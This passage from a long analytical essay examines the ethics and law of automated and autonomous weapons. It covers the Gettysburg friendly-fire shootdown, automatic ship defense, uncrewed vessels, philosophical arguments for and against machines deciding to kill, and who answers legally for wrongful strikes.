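Eyer says that known software faults delayed IFF replies, Link 16 position reports and electronic warfare messages, and that nobody had told the ship about the faults. If so, these safeguards were much less independent than they looked, since all three relied on the same faulty program.

The Navy has confirmed part of this account. A senior officer told The War Zone that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet, not only this cruiser. The Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis faults since the accident and started 15 training initiatives, but the officer said the repairs were still under way in December 2025.

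Hodges left the ship on January 30, 2025, less than six weeks after the shootdown. Officials said that the change was on schedule, according to *Commander of Navy Ship Involved in F/A-18 Friendly Fire Incident* (2025), and Hodges had served a standard tour of about two years. Some reports say that the Navy "relieved" him, but the U.S. Navy's *Gettysburg Holds At-Sea Change of Command Ceremony* (2025) uses the word in its usual naval sense, in which a new captain relieves the old one. The Navy says that it held people accountable for the shootdown but won't say whom or how. By contrast, it openly removed the *Truman*'s captain after the carrier hit a merchant ship in February 2025.

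Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, accepted some of the blame, writing that he had failed to assess the combined risk from faulty equipment and limited experience. The captain would have struggled to correct that risk alone, since he didn't control the training schedule or the fleet's software.

### Why automatic defense has met less moral objection

Automatic ship defenses have existed for decades, but campaigners have objected to them much less than to drones that target people. One good reason is that these defenses are meant to hit objects. Destroying a missile harms nobody, and letting it through could kill dozens of sailors. Crews also need automatic fire only for short periods, and the open sea has far fewer bystanders than a town. Automatic defense doesn't cover every weapon a warship can fire. The same launchers can hold Tomahawks, like those that hit the Minab school,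 but people choose a Tomahawk's targets beforehand.

Turning on automatic fire only for short periods can greatly reduce the risk of a wrongful shot. Suppose that 300 harmless aircraft pass a ship each day during a 200-day deployment, and that an automatic rule would wrongly fire at one in 100,000. If the crew leaves the rule on throughout, it applies to 60,000 aircraft, and the chance of at least one wrongful shot is about 45 percent. If they turn it on for only ten hours in total, it applies to about 125 aircraft, and the chance falls to about one in 800. The real benefit may be smaller, because crews turn on automatic defenses during attacks, when the air may be full of friendly jets.

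All three reasons are weaker in places like the Strait of Hormuz, where tankers, fishing boats and airliners pass close to warships. Automatic defense aims at objects, but the software could mistake an airliner full of people for a missile. The short time available to the crew helps justify automation, but it is also a danger because nobody may notice the mistake before the ship's missile hits the airliner.

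How sure a crew should be before firing depends on what else the object could be. Suppose a missile that gets through would kill 50 people on average. If the object might instead be an airliner carrying 200 people, then counting lives alone, firing makes sense only if it is more than 80 percent likely to be a missile. If it might instead be a friendly fighter with a crew of two, the threshold falls to about 4 percent. Few captains would accept killing their own pilots over a 4 percent chance of a missile, and they would be right to hesitate, because people who pose no threat have a strong claim not to be killed even when firing would save more lives on average.

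Crewed aircraft remain at risk from friendly fire, which brought down three American F-15s over Kuwait in March 2026, though nobody died. New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait* (2026) reported a few days later that most people suspected a Kuwaiti Patriot missile, while anonymous sources had told The Wall Street Journal that a Kuwaiti fighter jet was responsible. A February 2024 case was less serious because the target had no crew. Business Insider reports that a German warship mistakenly fired at an American Reaper drone over the Red Sea, but the missiles never reached it because the ship's radar malfunctioned.

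The moral case for automatic defense is therefore strongest for a narrow rule, such as one limited to low, fast objects close to the ship. The first Super Hornet, flying at about 150 meters a second and 2,000 feet, would have been too slow and too high for the example rule to cover. But a captain facing Houthi attacks also has to stop slow drones. A rule with a lower minimum speed and a higher maximum height to catch those drones could have covered the jet too, and then only its IFF reply would have protected it.

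### Decision aids and uncrewed vessels

Newer software gives crews more help without necessarily firing for them. Calabrese said that Aegis was gaining algorithms that show the probabilities or reasons behind a recommendation, and tools that divide work between sensors and match weapons with targets. Such an aid could have warned the *Gettysburg*'s crew that an object descending toward an aircraft carrier at landing speed was probably a jet coming in to land. But it would have needed the flight plan, which the crew barely had, and the warning would have been little use if it had got stuck in the same computer. Automation bias may also lead a crew under stress to follow a high-confidence recommendation too readily.

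Uncrewed vessels raise a harder problem because they may lose contact with the people in charge. Ukraine has attacked Russian warships with remotely controlled explosive boats since 2022. A larger armed vessel might stay at sea for weeks under the control of another ship. If an enemy jammed the link or sank the controlling ship, the vessel's systems might be unable to detect which had happened.

*Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman, Blais and Wu, 2020) proposes that commanders write an unmanned vessel's orders in a form that both people and computers can read. Software would check the orders for contradictions, and engineers would then test them in simulations. The study, funded by the missile maker Raytheon, applies this method to four missions, ranging from rescuing a sailor who has fallen overboard to fighting pirates attacking a merchant ship.

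In the hardest mission, an enemy makes a hospital ship transmit a warship's radio signals. If a swarm of robots reacts at once, it attacks friendly or neutral shipping, which is a war crime according to the study. The proposed safeguard is for a person to confirm the identification and authorize lethal force. The software check can't replace that person, because an order to sink any ship that transmits a warship's signals may contain no contradiction and still lead to an attack on a hospital ship.

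Brutzman and colleagues conclude that well-defined orders and secure messages can keep such vessels under human control over long distances and despite interference. That seems right for limits such as where a vessel may go and when it must stop. But if firing requires a person's confirmation and no message can get through, the vessel has to hold its fire. Commanders who want it to keep fighting have to give it some authority in advance:

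| What the vessel does after losing contact | Main danger |
|---|---|
| Holds fire and returns | An enemy can disarm it by jamming |
| Shoots only at incoming missiles | It may mistake an aircraft for a missile |
| Finishes an attack that a person has ordered | The target may have surrendered or moved among civilians |
| Searches for new targets | It may attack a harmless ship |

The usual case for automatic defense is much weaker for a vessel with nobody on board. If it sinks, the owner loses money and weapons but no lives, so it is hard to justify putting an airliner at any real risk to save it. The case is stronger if the vessel is protecting a crewed ship nearby, though its software would need to confirm that the ship is still there.

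Letting the vessel search for new targets is the most dangerous option, because it can search for so long. If it passes 100 harmless ships a day and its software mistakes one in 2,000 for a target, the chance that it has attacked a harmless ship is about 5 percent after one day and about 78 percent after 30 days. The war might also end in the meantime, and the vessel could not receive the news. An order that expires after a few hours without contact would prevent most of this, but an enemy with a good jammer could then stop the vessel from fighting.

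## Whether a machine may make the decision to kill

Better software might stop a drone from mistaking a tractor for a tank, but some people would still object to letting the drone decide whom to kill. Christof Heyns, a human rights lawyer who had reported to the United Nations on unlawful killings, separates these issues in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* (2017). He asks first whether machines can choose targets as well as soldiers do, and then whether they should have the power of life and death over people even if they can.

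To compare the answers, suppose that soldiers wrongly kill four people in every 100 strikes, and a machine sent on the same missions wrongly kills two. The law protects all of these people from attack, and nobody can intervene once the machine is on its way. Figures like these do not seem to be public for any real weapon.

### Machines without fear or anger

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin made the best-known argument for letting machines make the decision. Soldiers sometimes kill unlawfully out of fear, anger or a desire for revenge. A machine has no such feelings, and its owners can risk losing it. Arkin argues that if it therefore breaks the laws of war less often, fewer innocent people will die, so armies should use it. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) goes further, arguing that states would have a duty to use such machines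 once they comply with the laws of war as well as the average human-operated drone, because using them would also spare soldiers psychological harm and guilt.

Heyns opposed fully autonomous weapons but gave a good example in support of Arkin's position. A soldier meets a stranger who may be a fighter. The soldier might shoot at once, because waiting could be fatal. A robot could move closer and fire only if the stranger fired first. Over a whole war, this could save many civilians.

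Heller (2023), a law professor at the University of Copenhagen, argues that critics compare machines with a calm, rational soldier who does not exist. Bias, strong emotion and physical limits distort people's decisions, especially in combat. Heller thinks machines will eventually comply with the laws of war better than soldiers ever have.

Wrongful deaths can result from misidentification as well as passion. Renic and Schwarz (2023), in *Crimes of Dispassion*, cite a study that attributed close to half of the civilian casualties American forces caused in Afghanistan to misidentification. A machine's lack of passion does not prevent it from misidentifying people too.

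In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a mistake of this kind from experience. In August 2009, Ray Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers, 20 hours into a 27-hour battle in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, snipers reported movement, and the machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorized them to fire. They fired at the wrong place, and two Rangers were hurt, one of whom nearly lost his eyesight.

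Ramos wants people to make the decision to kill in close combat on the ground, though autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean. A child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. Ramos argues that soldiers can use context to judge which it is, whereas software only compares pixels with patterns it has learned.

This testimony supports both sides. Elite soldiers were wrong even though several sources agreed, as Heller would expect, and a machine doesn't get tired after 20 hours. But a machine that received the same reports might also have fired. Software's reliance on patterns doesn't show that it would misjudge the child more often than an exhausted soldier would. Only realistic tests could show that, and they would have to include enemies who try to deceive the software.

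Ramos also suggests a better objection to Arkin. AI that flagged contradictions in the reports might have changed the outcome that day, while leaving the decision with the platoon leader. So an army doesn't have to choose between a soldier alone and a machine alone. If a soldier with the machine's advice wrongly killed only one person per 100 strikes, an army that wanted to reduce errors would have reason to keep the soldier. Defenders of autonomy can reply that this arrangement won't always work, because radio links fail, missiles arrive within seconds, and soldiers may accept whatever the machine recommends.

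Counting unlawful deaths also leaves out acts of mercy. Heyns recalls that in December 1943 a German pilot, Franz Stigler, escorted a damaged Allied bomber to safety when he could have shot it down. A machine that fires whenever the law allows would never do this. Suppose that in every 100 strikes, such a machine would kill two fewer innocent people than soldiers would, but would also kill five lawful targets whom soldiers would have spared. A count of unlawful deaths would show only the improvement. Whether the overall result is worse depends partly on what the five would have done next, since a bomber crew may return to bomb again.

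### The risk to each civilian

Arkin's argument depends on the total number of lives saved. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, defend autonomous weapons without assuming that saving more people justifies endangering someone else. They ask whether each civilian could reasonably accept the risk.

The philosopher James Lenman gives an example in which each of 20 million people has a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so 40 deaths are expected. One policy halves everyone's risk, which leaves 20 expected deaths. Another lowers the risk for 19 million people to 1 in 19 million but raises it for the remaining million to 1 in 100,000, which leaves 11. The second policy saves more lives, but it seems wrong without some special justification because it makes some people less safe for the sake of others.

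Autonomous weapons can look like the second policy, because an army protects its own soldiers by exposing foreign civilians to a new danger. Simpson and Müller imagine a version of *The Wind in the Willows* in which only Toads have cars, and the Rats, Badgers and Moles risk being hit but gain nothing. They reply that soldiers already endanger civilians in war, so a new danger can still leave civilians safer if it replaces a greater one. In the same way, a new dam that might burst still makes the villagers below it safer if floods were more likely to drown them before it was built.

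Simpson and Müller argue that autonomous weapons must pose less risk to civilians than an all-human force would, and that this risk must be as low as technology can feasibly make it. If the weapons meet both conditions, some wrongful deaths may be nobody's fault. Sparrow argues that this gap in responsibility rules the weapons out, but Simpson and Müller reject that argument. They add that meeting the conditions doesn't settle whether using the weapons is right overall.

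Suppose 100,000 civilians in the hypothetical case share the danger equally. Over 100 strikes, each has a 4 in 100,000 chance of being wrongly killed if soldiers decide and a 2 in 100,000 chance if the machine does. The machine meets the first condition, but it fails the second if the army could have bought a version that wrongly killed only one person and chose a cheaper one instead.

An average can also hide a policy like Lenman's second one. Suppose the software mistakes shepherds' staffs for rifles, so that both victims are likely to come from the area's 1,000 shepherds. A shepherd's risk is now 2 in 1,000, fifty times as high as before, and the shepherds could reasonably object even though fewer civilians die overall. Human Rights Watch raises a similar concern, that biased training data or design choices could make autonomous weapons discriminate between groups of people.

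### Five times as many strikes

An army that no longer has to risk its soldiers may attack more often, which changes the totals:

| Who decides | Strikes | People wrongly killed |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | 100 | 4 |
| Machine | 100 | 2 |
| Machine | 200 | 4 |
| Machine | 500 | 10 |
| Soldiers | 500 | 20 |

The machine makes half as many errors per strike as the soldiers did, but it carries out five times as many strikes and so wrongly kills six more people. Each civilian's risk rises from 4 to 10 in 100,000, so the machine fails Simpson and Müller's first condition. But if the army would otherwise have sent soldiers on all 500 missions, the machine halves the risk. Whether the machine meets the condition therefore depends on what the army would have done without it, which outsiders can rarely find out.

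Arkin's argument could still support the 500 strikes if the extra ones prevented more than six civilian deaths, for instance by destroying rocket launchers that were firing at a city. An army that makes this argument needs evidence, because it could defend almost any increase in bombing by saying it hopes to shorten the war.

Legal review may not catch the problem because, as Heyns notes, lawyers judge compliance with the laws of war attack by attack, not in total. They could therefore find each of the 500 strikes acceptable. Heyns also worries that people will have less reason to prevent wars if machines do the killing. Simpson and Müller take seriously the related objection that such weapons could make going to war too easy.

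### How organized killing weakens restraint

Renic and Schwarz give a reason to expect more strikes and looser standards. They argue that much of the worst violence in history was cold and organized rather than passionate. When an organization sorts people into categories and kills them by procedure, its members lose some of their inhibitions. Autonomous weapons always kill this way, so they are likely to weaken their users' restraint, even though the weapons themselves feel no hatred.

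*Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence Without Moral Restraints* (2026) applies the psychologist Herbert Kelman's 1973 ideas about violence to "moral deskilling", in which people lose the ability to make moral judgments because they no longer practice making them. Kelman described three processes. In authorization, people stop asking whether a killing is right once an authority has approved it, and an operator may defer in the same way to software that seems smarter. Routinization divides the work into small technical tasks, which leaves fewer moments when anyone has to face the moral question. Dehumanization leads people to see the victims as items in a category.

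Renic and Schwarz's clearest example is Vietnam, where American commanders measured success by the number of enemy dead. Soldiers came to see anyone in ordinary Vietnamese clothes as a potential enemy. Wayne Smith, an American medic, recalled "a real incentivizing of death" that ruined the soldiers' values. Officials first said the later American drone program was targeting confirmed top-level terrorists, but standards fell as the strikes became routine. An intelligence source said that people following a target eventually stopped using the person's name. President Obama later said the program had begun to create "the illusion that it is not war".

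A defender of autonomous weapons can reply that people did all of this, whereas software doesn't grow callous and will apply the same threshold to its thousandth strike as to its first. Renic and Schwarz concede that organized procedures can also restrain violence, as the laws of war do. They acknowledge that dehumanization in the drone program occurred mainly among policymakers, while many accounts of drone use describe intimacy with the targets and psychological strain. But people choose the software's threshold and the class of target, and they can still become callous.

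If Renic and Schwarz are right, the machine's rate of two wrongful deaths per 100 strikes will rise. A commander might begin by sending it after tanks, then add trucks, and later any man standing near a truck. If the army counts those men as fighters, its recorded rate will stay at two while the true rate rises. The historical examples show that this can happen, but none involved autonomous weapons, so we can't tell from them how likely it is with such weapons. Outside inspectors could check for this expansion by tracking how an army's permitted targets change during a war.

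### The dignity of the person killed

Heyns's main objection would apply even to a machine that never hit the wrong person. He argues that people whom soldiers may lawfully kill still have a right to dignity, and that respecting it requires someone who understands what a life is to consider whether killing is necessary in that situation. Software can't understand this, so it is wrong to let software alone decide. The philosopher Peter Asaro, whose argument Heyns adopts, holds that attackers have no authority to use lethal force without deliberating, so they can't give a machine authority to do so.

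Heyns compares the programming of an autonomous weapon with laws that decide in advance who will die. Many lawyers think a mandatory death penalty violates the right to life because no judge can consider the particular case. In 2006, Germany's constitutional court struck down a law that would have let the defense minister order the military to shoot down a hijacked airliner, partly because the court found that the law violated the dignity of the people on board.

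Critics reply that "dignity" is too vague to support a ban. The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018) cites a historian of the idea who finds that its modern moral meaning has shallow roots. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* points out that supporters of a ban have struggled to agree on a feature that is common to all autonomous weapons, unique to them, and always a violation of dignity.

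The hypothetical case poses a more serious problem. To protect dignity, Heyns would keep the soldiers and accept two more wrongful deaths per 100 strikes. He acknowledges this tradeoff and compares it with the ban on torture, which human rights law upholds even where torture might save lives. But the ban on torture spares the victim the torture, whereas an enemy fighter dies whether a soldier or a machine shoots him. The two extra victims seem to have the stronger complaint, since they would lose their lives so that other people could die at human hands.

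Heyns also replies that the fighter's dignity is at stake along with that of the citizens in whose name the machine kills, and of everyone who would live in a world where a person facing death could not hope for mercy. These are real losses, but it is hard to see why they should outweigh the two lives the machine would save in every 100 strikes. If the machine instead causes ten deaths where humans would cause four, Heyns no longer has to choose between protecting dignity and saving lives, because both count against the machine.

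### Whether artillery and mines fail the same test

A gunner usually doesn't see the people a shell will kill, and they have no chance to beg for mercy. If autonomous weapons violate dignity for this reason, so does artillery. Simpson and Müller argue that people have become used to artillery, and that robots will come to seem normal too, as self-checkout machines did in supermarkets. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, also ask whether the usual moral concerns about autonomous weapons differ from those about long-distance weapons that people guide.

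Familiarity is a weak defense, since people can get used to things that are wrong. The comparison does, however, force supporters of the dignity argument to specify what it requires:

| Weapon | Does a person choose the individual? | Does a person judge the situation at about the time of the attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Rifle | Yes | Yes |
| Artillery fired at an enemy position | Usually not | Yes |
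| Anti-personnel mine | No | No |
| Drone that searches for hours without a link | No | No |

If dignity requires a person to choose each individual target, most artillery fire fails the test. Heyns requires only that a person deliberate at some point in the decision about an attack, not before every release of force, though he thinks closeness in time and place matters. Artillery can pass this test, but mines fail it. His position is consistent, and many states have banned anti-personnel mines under a 1997 treaty, although mainly because the mines harm civilians.

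The same test would allow some autonomous weapons. A shell may be in the air for a minute, and a drone might spend five minutes searching an otherwise empty field for tanks. The difference is one of degree, so it would be odd if killing the crews with the shell respected their dignity and killing them with the drone did not. Heyns accepts weapons that remain under meaningful human control, even if a person exercises that control well before the weapon fires. His objection is therefore strongest against a weapon that spends hours or days searching for people in places its users cannot see.

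### Acting for the right reasons

*Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, 2015) makes two objections that don't depend on the idea of dignity. The first is that no set of rules can capture good moral judgment, so a machine that follows rules will make moral mistakes. This objection is less convincing for AI that learns from examples, because nobody has to write all the rules down.

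Their second objection would apply even if the machine always made the right choice. Those who kill in war should do so for the right reasons, such as stopping an unjust attack. To act for a reason, one has to see something as counting in favor of the act. Machines can't do this, so there is something wrong with sending them to kill.

Two examples are meant to support the first step. In one, a racist soldier attacks only lawful targets but does so out of hatred. In the other, a sociopath kills enemy soldiers without feeling that killing is grave. Most people would be uneasy about sending either to war, even if neither ever broke the law. If so, people care about why soldiers kill as well as whom they kill.

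One reply is that the commander supplies the reasons and the machine is only a tool. Renic and Schwarz quote Heller's view that autonomous weapons "do not 'decide' at all" but carry out rules people have given them. This view seems right for a drone that finishes an attack on a tank its pilot has marked. It is less convincing if the software picks one man out of a crowd, because the commander had reasons for launching the drone but none for killing that particular man.

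Another reply is that a person's motives matter much less than the lives of the people around the target. If the sociopath wrongly killed two people per 100 strikes and ordinary soldiers killed four, many commanders would send the sociopath, though uneasily. Purves and colleagues largely accept this. They say their objection always counts against autonomous weapons but can be outweighed by other considerations, such as a large enough reduction in mistakes. They would presumably accept that halving wrongful deaths could justify using the machine. If the machine wrongly killed ten people for every four killed by soldiers, it would offer no such benefit.

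They apply the same reasoning to a mine that could recognize civilians. Unlike an ordinary mine, it would choose whom to kill, and it would be open to the objection that it does so without the right reasons. Yet it could still be the better weapon because it would spare civilians, and it would be very strange to insist on the ordinary mine just because it avoids that objection.

### The argument from survival

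Ukraine's supporters can argue that a country may use otherwise objectionable weapons if it needs them to survive an unjust invasion. On this view, Ukraine may use drones that choose their own targets if they could prevent its defeat by a larger army. Andrew Hoskins, the Edinburgh professor, told UNITED24 Media that a country facing an existential threat "will use whatever means possible", and that international law will always clash with this to some extent.

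Hoskins's prediction about what countries will do doesn't show that they are right to do it. Taken literally, "whatever means possible" would also permit poison gas. The laws of war bind defenders as well as aggressors, partly because both sides usually say they are fighting for survival. A narrower and more plausible argument is that a defender may accept somewhat more risk of error to avoid a catastrophe, but may not attack civilians or ignore the duty to distinguish them from soldiers.

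The narrower argument also requires that the weapons be necessary. Much of the benefit reported in Ukraine comes from software that finishes an attack after a pilot has chosen the target. Survival can justify letting the drone choose the target only if doing so adds substantially to that benefit. Ukraine's rule that people must verify targets suggests that its defense ministry has not fully adopted the argument.

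In the hypothetical case, the country needs the argument from survival to justify 500 strikes but not 100, because at 100 the machine already does less harm than the soldiers. Six more wrongful deaths could be tragic but acceptable if the extra strikes stopped an army that was killing thousands of civilians. If the extra strikes only destroyed a few more trucks, the country would be using survival as an excuse for those deaths.

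A related argument is that an enemy will build these weapons anyway, so refusing them only weakens the side that refuses. Simpson and Müller answer that states agreed to give up anti-personnel mines. That example is less reassuring now, because Finland, Poland and the Baltic states have left the mine-ban treaty out of fear of Russia.

### Which objections better technology would answer

Better sensors and training could answer the objection that machines misidentify people. Sparrow's *Robots and respect* surveys the usual criticisms and concludes that autonomous attacks on insurgents or infantry in cities are unlikely to be ethical for the foreseeable future. But it finds that none of those criticisms shows the weapons are inherently unable to tell targets from civilians, or that using them in limited roles must be wrong.

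Greater accuracy could make the problems of scale and restraint worse. An army has more reason to use a cheap weapon often if it is accurate, and its commanders have less reason to look closely at each strike. Halving the machine's error rate again, to one wrongful death per 100 strikes, would still leave five wrongful deaths in 500 strikes, one more than the soldiers caused in 100 strikes. Limits on the number of strikes and on permitted targets would address these problems more directly than better software.

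Programmers could imitate mercy by telling a machine to spare damaged aircraft that are flying home. This would save some crews, and so answer part of Heyns's concern. But the crews' lives would depend on a rule someone wrote months earlier, and no person would be there to make an exception in a case the rule didn't cover.

Accuracy alone can't answer the arguments from dignity and right reasons. To meet them, a machine would have to understand what a life is, or act for reasons of its own. Simpson and Müller report Sparrow's view that a machine so much like a person would probably have a life of moral value too, and that sending it to war in a soldier's place would therefore no longer spare anyone.

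## Who answers for a wrong strike

Someone has to discover that a strike was wrong before anyone can answer for it. Assessment, the last step of the kill chain, is an early chance to find out, but armed forces use it mainly to decide whether to attack again.

### What damage assessment misses

American analysts first assess the physical damage, then whether the target can still function, and finally how its loss affects the larger system it belonged to, such as a navy or an air-defense network. Overhead images are good evidence of physical damage, but a hole in the middle of a roof doesn't show whether the missile killed sailors or schoolchildren. Kumar (2026) notes in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?* that some impact marks at Minab were centered on the buildings and one was on the roof of a medical clinic.

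To identify the dead, Human Rights Watch researchers matched lists of victims with names on body bags and caskets while the Iranian government was restricting the internet, according to Kumar, who works for the group. An American official told NPR that the military's own inquiry still had to "confirm that it was indeed civilians that were killed".

A command that judges its targeting software by damage assessments alone can badly overrate it. Suppose missiles destroy 950 of the 1,000 buildings on a target list. The recorded success rate is 95 percent whether all 1,000 buildings were military or 100 of them were schools and clinics.

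### The records an inquiry needs

To explain a wrong strike, investigators have to reconstruct what each person could see at the time. When software took part, they need more than the order to fire:

| Record | What it can show |
|---|---|
| Sensor data, with times | Whether the target looked civilian, and how old the pictures were |
| Database entries | Where the label came from and when anyone last checked it |
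| The recommendation as it appeared on the screen | What the officer knew, including any score or warning |
| Software version and settings | Whether the program made the mistake and would repeat it |
| Log of approvals | Who approved the strike, when, and which files they had opened |

Investigators need to know what the officer's screen showed, because it may have shown less than the computer stored. Suppose a program calculated a 70 percent chance that a vehicle was a tank and a 25 percent chance that it was a tractor, but displayed only a red symbol marked "tank". Whoever designed the display hid a serious doubt from the officer, but investigators who see only the stored figures may think the officer ignored it.

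Investigators need to know which version of the software was used in the strike, because engineers keep changing it. If they retrain the program the night after the strike, the new version may label the tractor correctly, but that doesn't show what the officer saw. A language model can give different answers to the same question even on the same day, so investigators also need the text it produced at the time.

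An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion, proposes a record for every strike that AI recommends. The record would name the model, its confidence, the checks people made and any doubts about the training data. Before approval, an operator would read out the main items and the commander would acknowledge each one. This would take seconds and make it harder for a commander to say later that nobody had mentioned the doubts.

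A searching drone without a video link leaves much less evidence, because it destroys itself and sends nothing back. After the reported attack near Bakhmut, for example, video from later flights could show what the drones had hit, but not what the software had recognized or whether one of the soldiers had his hands up. The army can and should still record the decisions people made before takeoff, including the search area, the time limit, the class of target and the software version, since jamming the drone in flight doesn't affect those records.

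Records are also of little use to outsiders if the military keeps them secret. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that by mid-October the Pentagon's unpublished report on Minab had been nearly finished for months. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a full report could expose intelligence sources, but the Navy published its report on the *Gettysburg* with the sensitive parts blacked out.

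Secrecy also keeps victims from learning the truth, which they may be owed. If the parents in Minab received only money, they still would not know why their children died. Under United Nations principles that the Nuhanovic Foundation sets out, states should investigate violations promptly, thoroughly and impartially, and publicly disclosing the truth is itself a form of reparation.

### The responsibility gap

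Good records may show that everyone did their job properly and the machine still killed the wrong person. The philosopher Andreas Matthias named this problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). Matthias argued that people can fairly answer for what a machine does only if they can control it and know enough about how it will behave. The maker of an ordinary machine can usually predict what it will do, but a machine that learns from experience may come to behave in ways that neither its maker nor its user could foresee. Society then has to give up such machines or accept that sometimes nobody is responsible for the harm they do.

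Robert Sparrow applied this argument to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly shown that they want to surrender, and asks who could be held responsible.

Programmers may be to blame if they were careless. But if they warned the army that the aircraft might attack the wrong people, the army accepted that risk. And if the aircraft makes its own choices, blaming its programmers is like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. The commander sent the aircraft but did not choose the target, and Sparrow thinks that blaming the commander becomes less fair as the machine becomes more independent. Punishing the machine itself would be pointless, because it can't suffer or regret what it did.

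Sparrow believes that a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths it causes, partly out of respect for the dead. It would therefore be wrong to use a weapon that nobody can answer for. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for an adult to control everything they do but aren't mature enough to bear full responsibility.

The argument depends on the machine occupying this middle position. A drone that mistakes tractors for tanks is hardly making its own choices the way a grown child does, and decision-support software leaves the order to a person. But a milder version of the problem can arise with both. A programmer, an analyst and a commander may each have done too little wrong to deserve much blame, even when the result is terrible.

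### Answers to the gap

Commanders can be held responsible for using a weapon even if they can't predict its behavior in detail. Someone who releases an aggressive dog in a playground doesn't know which child it will bite but is still to blame. Likewise, if a drone sent over farmland has a 63 percent chance of attacking something harmless before it finds a tank, the commander who sent it can't call the death of a tractor driver unforeseeable.

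This answer is weaker when the commander had good evidence that the risk was small. If careful tests put the chance of a mistake at one in 10,000, the risk may have been reasonable to take even if the mistake happens. Simpson and Müller accept that some such deaths are nobody's fault. Nobody is at fault either when a shell with a hidden defect lands on a house, and few people think this makes all artillery wrong. Sparrow's requirement that someone be to blame for every wrongful death therefore seems too strict, and a better one is that someone must answer for how large the risk was.

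Responsibility can also be shared. Suppose a developer leaves tractors out of the training pictures, a tester never tries the drone over farmland, and a commander launches it at harvest time without asking how it was trained or tested. Each can answer for their own omission. But each may blame the other two, so the army has to decide beforehand who must test for what and who may approve using the drone in a new place.

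Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens suggest in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015) that a senior person could accept responsibility in advance as a condition of holding the post. A general who has to answer for every wrong strike has a strong reason to demand better tests, and the victims' families would know whom to hold to account. The arrangement could justify making the general explain the mistake in public or resign. But agreeing to take the blame doesn't make someone guilty, so imprisoning a general who did nothing wrong would be unjust.

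### When the nearest operator gets the blame

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, worries more that the wrong person will be blamed than that nobody will. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. When the system fails, the nearest operator takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

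One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only whether the valve had received the signal to close. The operators took the light to mean the valve had closed. They made serious mistakes, but the designers of the panel had made those mistakes much more likely.

An officer who approves software's recommendations can be blamed for a wrong strike that other people's decisions helped cause. The log includes the officer's name but may omit the people who chose the error rate, the number of reviewers and the pace. After the *Gettysburg* shot down an American jet, investigators called the captain's decision unreasonable, but the captain had no control over the faulty software or the training schedule.

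Operators can still be at fault even if Elish is right. An officer who had the time and evidence to recognize a school should answer for failing to look. But a rule requiring a human to approve each strike can provide someone to blame without giving that person much control. The standard of meaningful human control is supposed to prevent this.

### What the law can reach

Legal responsibility often depends on a person's state of mind. Suppose several officers each approve an attack on a school that software has labeled a naval building. An officer who knows it is a school and wants to hit it acts with *intent*. Another sees a warning that the record is seven years old and realizes the building may now be civilian, but approves the attack anyway to save time. That is *recklessness*, or knowingly taking an unjustified risk. An officer who overlooks a warning that a careful person would have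 read is *negligent*. An officer who checks recent pictures and a second source, but is still wrong because the school opened last week, has made an honest and reasonable mistake.

The law treats intentional attacks on schools as war crimes. It is less settled in the other cases:

| Legal route | Who answers | Recklessness | Negligence | Reasonable mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War crimes law | A person | Disputed | No | No |
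| Criminal command responsibility | A superior | If the subordinate committed a crime | No | No |
| Military discipline | A service member | Yes | Yes | No |
| State responsibility | The country | Yes | Usually | Disputed |
| Supplier liability | A company | If its product was at fault, but rarely in war | Same | Same |

International bodies have often counted recklessness as enough for a war crime. Kumar cites the ICRC's study of customary law and the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which held in 2003 that someone who "recklessly attacks civilians acts willfully". As an example of recklessness, the jurist Antonio Cassese described a person who shells a town at high and unjustifiable risk to civilians without meaning to kill them. The US military, however, generally takes "willfully" to mean deliberately. After American aircraft attacked the hospital in Kunduz in 2015, the military found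 that some personnel had broken the law of armed conflict, but it said that the term "war crime" is typically reserved for intentional acts.

Trust in software can make recklessness harder to prove, because a reckless person has to be aware of the risk. An officer who acts on a ten-year-old record knowing that nobody has checked it is taking a known risk, but one who believes that the software has checked it may be only negligent, even if the belief is foolish. The officer's superiors may still be reckless if they knew that the trust was misplaced.

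Under the doctrine of command responsibility, set out in the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, superiors answer for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' violations if they knew of them or had information that should have alerted them. Criminal courts usually require that a subordinate committed a crime. A drone cannot commit one, and an analyst who made an honest mistake did not. A prosecutor would therefore do better to examine the commander's own decision to use the drone or to shorten the checks.

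*Military discipline.* American military law has no separate list of war crimes, so prosecutors normally use ordinary offenses such as murder. Brian Cox, a retired military lawyer whom Kumar quotes, says applying these to targeting decisions is like "forcing a square peg through a round hole". Joseph Orenstein's Just Security article on Minab, *When Intelligence Fails*, points to a simpler charge. In a passage quoted in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Minab Revisited* (2026), Orenstein argues that Article 92 of the military code requires only proof that someone had a legal duty and culpably neglected it.

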